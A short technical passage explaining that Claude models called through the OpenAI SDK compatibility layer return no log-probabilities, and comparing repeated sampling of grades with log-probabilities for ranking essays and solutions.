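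Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through software written for OpenAI's service, but they cannot get log-probabilities this way. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide, lists the log-probability field as always empty in its table of supported features.

When a service returns only text, a user can ask for the same grade several times and average the results. This works if the distribution is wide. Ten sampled grades each for essays A and B would put them in the right order about 99% of the time. Sampling works badly for sharply overconfident verdicts. If the probability of "yes" is 0.999 for one solution and 0.9999 for another, 20 samples will all be "yes" 98% of the time for the first and 99.8% for the second. Log-probabilities would separate the two solutions in a single run, while sampling would take thousands of runs.
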